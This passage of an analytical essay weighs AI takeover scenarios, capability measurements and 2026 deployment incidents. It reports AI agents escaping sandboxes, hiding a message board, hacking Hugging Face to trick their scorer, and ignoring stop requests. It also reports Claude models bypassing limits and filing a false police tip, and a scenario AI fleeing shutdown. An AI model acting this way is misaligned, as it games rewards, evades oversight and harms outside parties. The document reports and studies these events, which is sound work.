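The MIRI researcher also expects the leading companies to stay close together, but still expects disaster because more competitors make it harder for anyone to stop. On this view, if one country paused, others would overtake it, and if both superpowers paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere. The researcher thinks only the race ending is realistic and that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". For example, the researcher thinks national leaders would probably respond to a misaligned AI by asking for better oversight, when they would need a fundamentally different kind of system.

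The researcher also expects a system like Agent-4 to escape its data centre as a precaution, since it will have read *AI 2027* and know that the committee might shut it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered this but judged it less likely, because someone would eventually notice the escape and an AI that stays put can expect to keep gaining authority. They wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and they don't recommend it as a plan.

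### The timeline and the authors' own grades

Buterin says most critics of *AI 2027* have focused on its speed. One target was the forecast of how quickly AI would learn to complete longer coding tasks. In one version of the model, each doubling in task length took 10% less time than the one before. As in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, or 50 months if the first takes five. The blogger titotal objected that such a curve shoots up within a few years almost wherever it starts, so the forecast date depends more on the assumption that doubling times shrink than on evidence about current AI.

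The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model. It also stresses that 2027 was its most likely year at the time of publication, and that its median dates were later. It argues that much the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how fast the takeoff is than on when it starts.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first few months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. In February they found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

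The individual results behind the average vary widely. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model actually reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on a graph they had published and now say contained an error.

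If progress ran at 65% of the predicted speed, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff. By November 2026, METR's findings about Anthropic had led them to move their forecasts earlier again.

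These grades support the authors' general sense of where AI was heading, though progress was somewhat slower than they predicted. The grades don't bear on the choices that decide the ending. The two branches are identical until October 2027, so no prediction about 2025 can favour one over the other. Benchmark scores and revenue also don't show whether a company would detect sabotage, how officials would vote or whether defenders could stop a biological attack. Someone who agrees with "AI as Normal Technology" could accept all the 2025 figures and still expect most organisations to take decades to give AI much authority.

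### A scenario in which governments act

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

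*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a plan that stipulates that America makes wise decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. Its authors think China would accept a deal because it shares many of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

The deal doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. They take joint control of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both sides inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, which gives the plan a deadline. Alexander also doubts that the agreement would last indefinitely, since the New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 and the nuclear deal with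 Iran barely lasted two years.

In the mid-2030s both countries pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Because they don't assume these systems are aligned, they keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Billions of copies then spend years on alignment research. Alexander says these controls wouldn't contain a true superintelligence. The plan therefore accepts much of the standard argument about superintelligence, and depends on a long period in which AI is extremely useful but people can still contain it.

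Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, the intelligence explosion would be much faster than the one the deal had prevented. The deal pauses software progress from about 2030, but the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. That would be enough to run 10,000 times as many copies of the same AI researcher. The extra computing power could also help with safety research.

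The political assumptions are at least as demanding. A commenter on the announcement observed that politicians would first have to see AI and relations with China as one problem, while many now see them as separate. The commenter also wondered why a government frightened enough to make such a deal would leave the technology with private companies when it could take them over.

Because the scenario assumes that the United States acts wisely, it can test only whether the plan would work if a government adopted it. The detail is useful for that purpose because it allowed Forethought to object to a particular growth rate in a particular year, which would be impossible with a general call for international cooperation.

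### What happens when people play it out

Tabletop exercises divide the decisions among different people, who may do things a single author wouldn't think of. In Intelligence Rising, a game designed by AI researchers, players run governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research projects each round, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two co-authors, describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

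Several patterns recurred. Races between players made the game's world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but then had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. *AI 2027* contains most of the same elements, including a stolen model and last-minute talks.

That resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. Players in such games are often already interested in AI risk, and the designers decide in advance what AI will be able to do. The 43 games are also partly out of date, because the last of them took place before AI was doing much of the leading companies' research.

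The MIRI researcher asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics from the exercises behind *AI 2027*. These would be useful but need careful interpretation. If AI took over in 15 of 25 games, for example, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80% because the sample is so small. That rate would also describe only people playing by one set of rules.

Tabletop exercises also have no good way to represent a superintelligence. A human player can't think of moves beyond human ability, so a game may understate what the AI could do. If the facilitator instead declares that the AI's plan works, the result depends on the facilitator's assumption about what the AI can do.

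RAND avoided part of this problem in the Infinite Potential exercises it ran in 2025 by starting them after things had gone wrong. In its "Day After" format, players act as senior American officials during a crisis, then consider what the government should have done beforehand. In an exercise called Robot Insurgency, AI systems carry out destructive cyberattacks, and the players don't know who, if anyone, is directing them. The response they favoured depended heavily on the answer. Officials can threaten a foreign government or negotiate with it, but against an AI that nobody controls they might need that same government's help. An exercise like this can reveal gaps in a government's preparations, but it can't show how likely the attack is, because the designers have already decided that it happens.

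### Why detail makes a story convincing

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a cause.

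A long scenario contains hundreds of causes, each of which may be reasonable given the one before. The chance that all of them happen is still much lower than the chance of any one, as with the invented six-step chain. The MIRI researcher, who admires *AI 2027*, calls it unrealistically smooth because wars, scandals and sudden tariffs will interrupt real events, and most interruptions cause delay. Adding a particular interruption would make the story more realistic but less likely, because it is one more thing that has to happen.

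Writing several contrasting scenarios helps a little. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, offers five, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can check whether a policy would work in all of them. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control the best systems. In "The Plateau", a shortage of data limits progress and models still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026. This scenario has held up poorly, since AI solved famous problems in mathematics that year.

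Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an outcome because one route to it is unlikely. Suppose Agent-4 is misaligned, researchers have a 50% chance of finding out in time, and the committee has a 50% chance of stopping its use if they do. The route in the race ending, where people discover the problem and carry on anyway, then has only a 25% chance. But Agent-4 also stays in use if nobody discovers the problem, which brings the total chance of continued use to 75%. If independent defenders could then stop a takeover half the time, the chance of a takeover would be about 38%, still higher than that of the published route. An estimate that left out the defenders would be twice as high.

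## Tests of what current systems can and cannot do

Much of the argument over the timeline of *AI 2027* was about one trend in METR's data, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Nobody can test a superintelligence, so measurements like this are only indirect evidence about the capability assumptions. They show how fast current systems are improving and whether they have hit any of the ceilings that critics expect.

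### How METR measures task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

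P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. With a two-hour horizon and b = 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long an AI works alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The professionals also start each task without any background, so their two hours are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

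GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 models were almost too capable for the tests to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had too few hard tasks to tell strong models apart. METR later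 warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), from one working week to ten. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year, so it grew less than fourfold each year.

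Models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points to a likely reason. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research. It would also be hard to apply to planning a takeover, because an AI couldn't practise on thousands of real governments to find out what works.

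### How far to trust the horizon

Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

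Outside that range, the usual assumption held fairly well. The critique therefore mainly weakens comparisons with early models, whose horizons grew partly because gains in that range were easy, and gives little reason to discount the growth since then. But nobody can yet check whether the same relation holds for tasks that take people months, and forecasts of automated research depend on tasks of that length.

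The human times are also uncertain. In January, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is about four months of progress, so such an error would hardly change a forecast of when AI will reach a given horizon.

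A bias that grew with task length would matter more. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, it would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

Critics think the largest error is in the other direction, toward overstating what AI systems can do. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported measurements of how well coding agents perform in the company's own research, and Google has released similar figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these figures with METR's trend in the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating the trend gave 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes)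 and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The 26.7-hour figure is itself an extrapolation from other benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which could matter a lot at an 80% threshold. If 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to skill, such as missing data, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks.

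Still, METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, so a large gap is plausible. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 133-fold gap would amount to only about two years of progress. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than that between June and October. If that continues, METR's curve is a poor guide to when AI could run a research project alone, let alone a long campaign against human opposition.

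### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic directly examined whether AI is speeding up AI research. A small METR team, working the equivalent of two or three full-time employees, spent mid-August to the end of October 2026 inside the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

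METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 times the old rate of progress to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did before, compared with about 17 months at 1.4 times.

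Unreleased models are important to the result. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders who rely on public releases may therefore notice an acceleration late.

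METR attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but that figure is a guess. It thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind those judgements. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case that progress has sped up is therefore considerably stronger than the public case that AI caused the speedup.

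Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was more cautious than its private one. In a public report in August, the company said the speedup was significant but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version of the report put the central estimate only slightly under two and allowed that the speedup might already have passed that mark. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

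Starting from the assessment, Cotra infers that Anthropic's researchers are working roughly ten times as fast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still appear later. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

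### Ordinary work and reliability

Most of the evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to a job. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, gave models work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standard it expects of its employees. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

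*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests in November with six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

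Models can therefore average 82% and still replace nobody, if every piece of work has a flaw that a person must fix. But if Epoch scored the two rounds in the same way, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points from one version to the next, so this may soon change. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, which could be a more lasting problem, because a system that can't recognise better work will have trouble improving by checking itself.

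An average score is also a poor measure of how dependable a model is. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring that accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The 99% horizon could be far shorter than the other two. On METR's curve with b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks, but 99% only of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

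Small failure rates add up over a long sequence. A plan with 50 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, would work only 22% of the time if every step had to succeed at the first attempt. An AI could retry a step if nobody noticed the failure, such as a search for flaws in its own copy of a program. Unreliability would matter most in steps where a single mistake could expose the plan.

### Forecasting and persuasion

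Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI cannot become much better than trained people at two skills, forecasting and persuasion. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasting by asking models and people about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In the first comparison, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024).

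By October 2025, the gap between superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at forecasting, and the best model was small. The institute reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. That is roughly the difference between giving a 72% and a 68% probability to what happened. Extending the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

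The claim of a human ceiling allows AI to match good human teams. To refute it, a model would have to keep pulling ahead of the best teams, including ones with AI tools. Many of ForecastBench's questions are also about figures such as share prices and temperatures, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about geopolitical events. Still, the narrowing gap is evidence against the idea that forecasting needs some human insight that language models lack.

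Experiments on persuasion have given stronger evidence against the sceptics. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in 64% of the pairs where the human and GPT-4 were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

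Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower, covering only persuading people to act against their own interests. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to testing that. People took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Quiz-takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68% of the time and human persuaders, who were paid for success, about 60% of the time. Wrong answers cost the quiz-takers money, so some of them did act against their interests. But they lost very little and had no strong views about trivia, so we can't infer from this that an AI could persuade an official to hand over control of a weapon.

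The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that bigger models won't automatically become irresistibly persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by as much as 27%. Both had a larger effect than the model's size or its knowledge of the listener. The gains came largely from making more factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

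All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are only a lower bound on how persuasive AI can be.

### Mathematics and the uneven profile

In mathematics, AI quickly went from being a useful assistant to solving famous problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a silver medal. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, enough for gold. By late 2026, AI had moved on to famous open problems such as Navier–Stokes.

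These results weaken any argument that infers a lasting limit from poor performance today. Someone who judged AI's mathematical potential by its mistakes a few years ago would have been badly wrong, and AI could improve similarly on METR's judgement tasks if developers found a good way to score them. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a program can check a proof, an AI can try any number of times, and no opponent changes the problem in the meantime. Even coding, which shares some of these advantages, hasn't kept pace in every model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

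The abilities that Bostrom listed as means of taking over also differ in how quickly an attempt can be checked. Hacking is like mathematics, since an attacker can test a break-in on a private copy of the target's software and know at once whether it worked. Much of AI research also has quick tests, such as whether a program runs faster. Strategy and large-scale social manipulation mostly lack them, and research into new weapons or machines needs physical experiments. An AI could therefore far surpass humans at breaking into computers but remain mediocre at deciding what to do next. A person with bad intentions could supply the missing judgement, so such a system might be dangerous well before it could take over by itself.

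The results in mathematics neither establish nor rule out near-omnipotence in other areas. In the invented six-step chain, they are a good reason to raise the estimated probability that someone builds a superintelligence. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could gain access and defeat resistance, because none of these tests set a model against defenders with strong AI of their own.

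## What deployment has looked like so far: adoption, incidents and official responses

By 2026, people had used AI agents enough to check some assumptions about access, institutions and speed of adoption against real events. These systems were far weaker than a superintelligence, so this experience is most informative about how people and organisations behave around AI.

### Fast adoption of agents, slow adoption of driverless cars

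More than a billion people use AI, and many have begun to let it act for them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month.

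This supports the AI Futures Project's argument that adoption can bypass institutions, since anyone can connect an email account without asking an employer or a regulator. People who set up an account may rarely use the agent, but it may still have access to their email.

Driverless cars have spread much more slowly, even though their safety record is good. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The cars give over half a million rides a week. But on 11 November California barred them from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide,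 for the second time that year.

The theory of slow diffusion predicts this kind of interruption. A regulator acted after a few mistakes even though the cars' average record was good, partly because the cars make their mistakes on public roads, where police can see them. Work inside AI companies is much harder for outsiders to see, and these companies have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened inside such companies or in tests of their models.

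### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted most of the agents to work alone, in separate sandboxes without internet access. The agents found ways to use a shared internal service for installing software to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which ran with fewer safeguards than the company's products have.

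METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Greenblatt (2026), one of its three investigators, reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board within a week and about 700 joined the attack. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that most of the agents OpenAI was testing never found the board. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack took part.

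The agents' main motive seems to have been to get a good score. Each agent had to obtain a hidden answer by exploiting a particular flaw, and within four hours the group had worked out how to get the answers by cheating. The agents concluded from published material about the test that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. Greenblatt found that their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had got the answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

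The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI's account includes a picture of a boat-racing game like the one Mueller used to argue that programmers can fix such faults. But in this incident, the agents got into another company's computers before the programmers fixed anything.

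The incident also bears on the standard argument's claims about instrumental convergence and cooperation between AIs. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials, information and access that might be useful to the group, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. The agents also cooperated without anyone telling them to. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, and about 5% of the activity came from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the hope that AI agents with separate tasks will act like separate employees. However, they didn't act as one mind either, since they sometimes blocked each other's work and ignored requests to stop.

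### How OpenAI found out

In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The leaders of that response didn't know about the board or understand its importance. By 8 July the agents had made a new board.

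The attack on Hugging Face began about two days later. OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, after a security alert. By the end of that day, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The first message had appeared on 12 May, 68 days before the alert.

The company then stopped the tests and locked away the main model, and it reports no effect on customer data. But thezvi notes that the agents had already reached the files they were after and had mostly stopped before anyone shut them out of Hugging Face. The damage was therefore limited partly because their goal was so limited.

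METR has stronger evidence about the agents' motives than about how well OpenAI contained the agents. Its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and focused on 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's copy of the report. The investigation agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own network, so most public information about both comes from OpenAI.

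### Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four smaller incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

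Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. People couldn't have read that many, so a company now relies partly on AI to find out what its AI has done.

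The mistaken belief that nothing was real explains only part of this behaviour. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that Claude wasn't in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic says the models otherwise stuck to their exercises, never hid evidence and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

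The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Mythos 5. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards, and found no resulting harm.

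In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described misbehaviour by Claude on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic called the impact minimal and said most of these cases were "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

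In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then carry them out. On 18 July it sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

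### Where the access came from

These incidents happened during testing or companies' internal use, in some cases before the model's release. Rules that apply only to public release would not have covered them. Britain's agreement with OpenBrain in *AI 2027* has the same gap. Haiku 4.5 was already available to customers, so a released model can also cause trouble when its developer uses it in a new way.

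None of the systems was close to omnipotent. Filling in a web form takes no unusual ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled enough to find previously unknown flaws, but they also relied on an internal service with internet access and on login details that people had left exposed online. MIRI argues that companies won't keep useful AI isolated. In this case OpenAI did try to isolate its agents, but the attempt failed because it left a connection open for installing software.

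Better precautions could probably have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says later tests suggest that the safeguards on the company's products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI through outside restrictions. It also means OpenAI had better safeguards but didn't fully apply them when testing an unreleased model's hacking ability, where it had the most reason to expect an attack.

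### What the companies changed

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. It also delayed GPT-6 Astra, which it judged capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then tested whether models given the hardest tasks from the July evaluation would attack nearby systems. Without product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also began running alignment tests that can block a model before internal use, which addresses the weakness exposed in July.

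Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. The company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations in October.

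Later in September, OpenAI shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, so good behaviour in one version does not guarantee good behaviour in the next. The delay was fairly short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

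AI companies have paused some work despite competition. In August, OpenAI paused some work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made slowing down unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic had paused some training too, but neither company was stopping altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

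Both companies also gave more outside assessors access. The Decoder reported that METR had called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors should see problems sooner than outsiders who have to wait for a public report, but they still depend on the companies for access.

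### What governments did

Governments had less direct influence on these events. The White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

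The lawsuit could make companies more careful by holding them liable for what happens in their own tests. But it came four months after the attack, and a court may take years to decide it.

The United States and China also began to talk about AI. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That agreement is still very far from the shared chip inspections in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

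### Doubts about unreleased models

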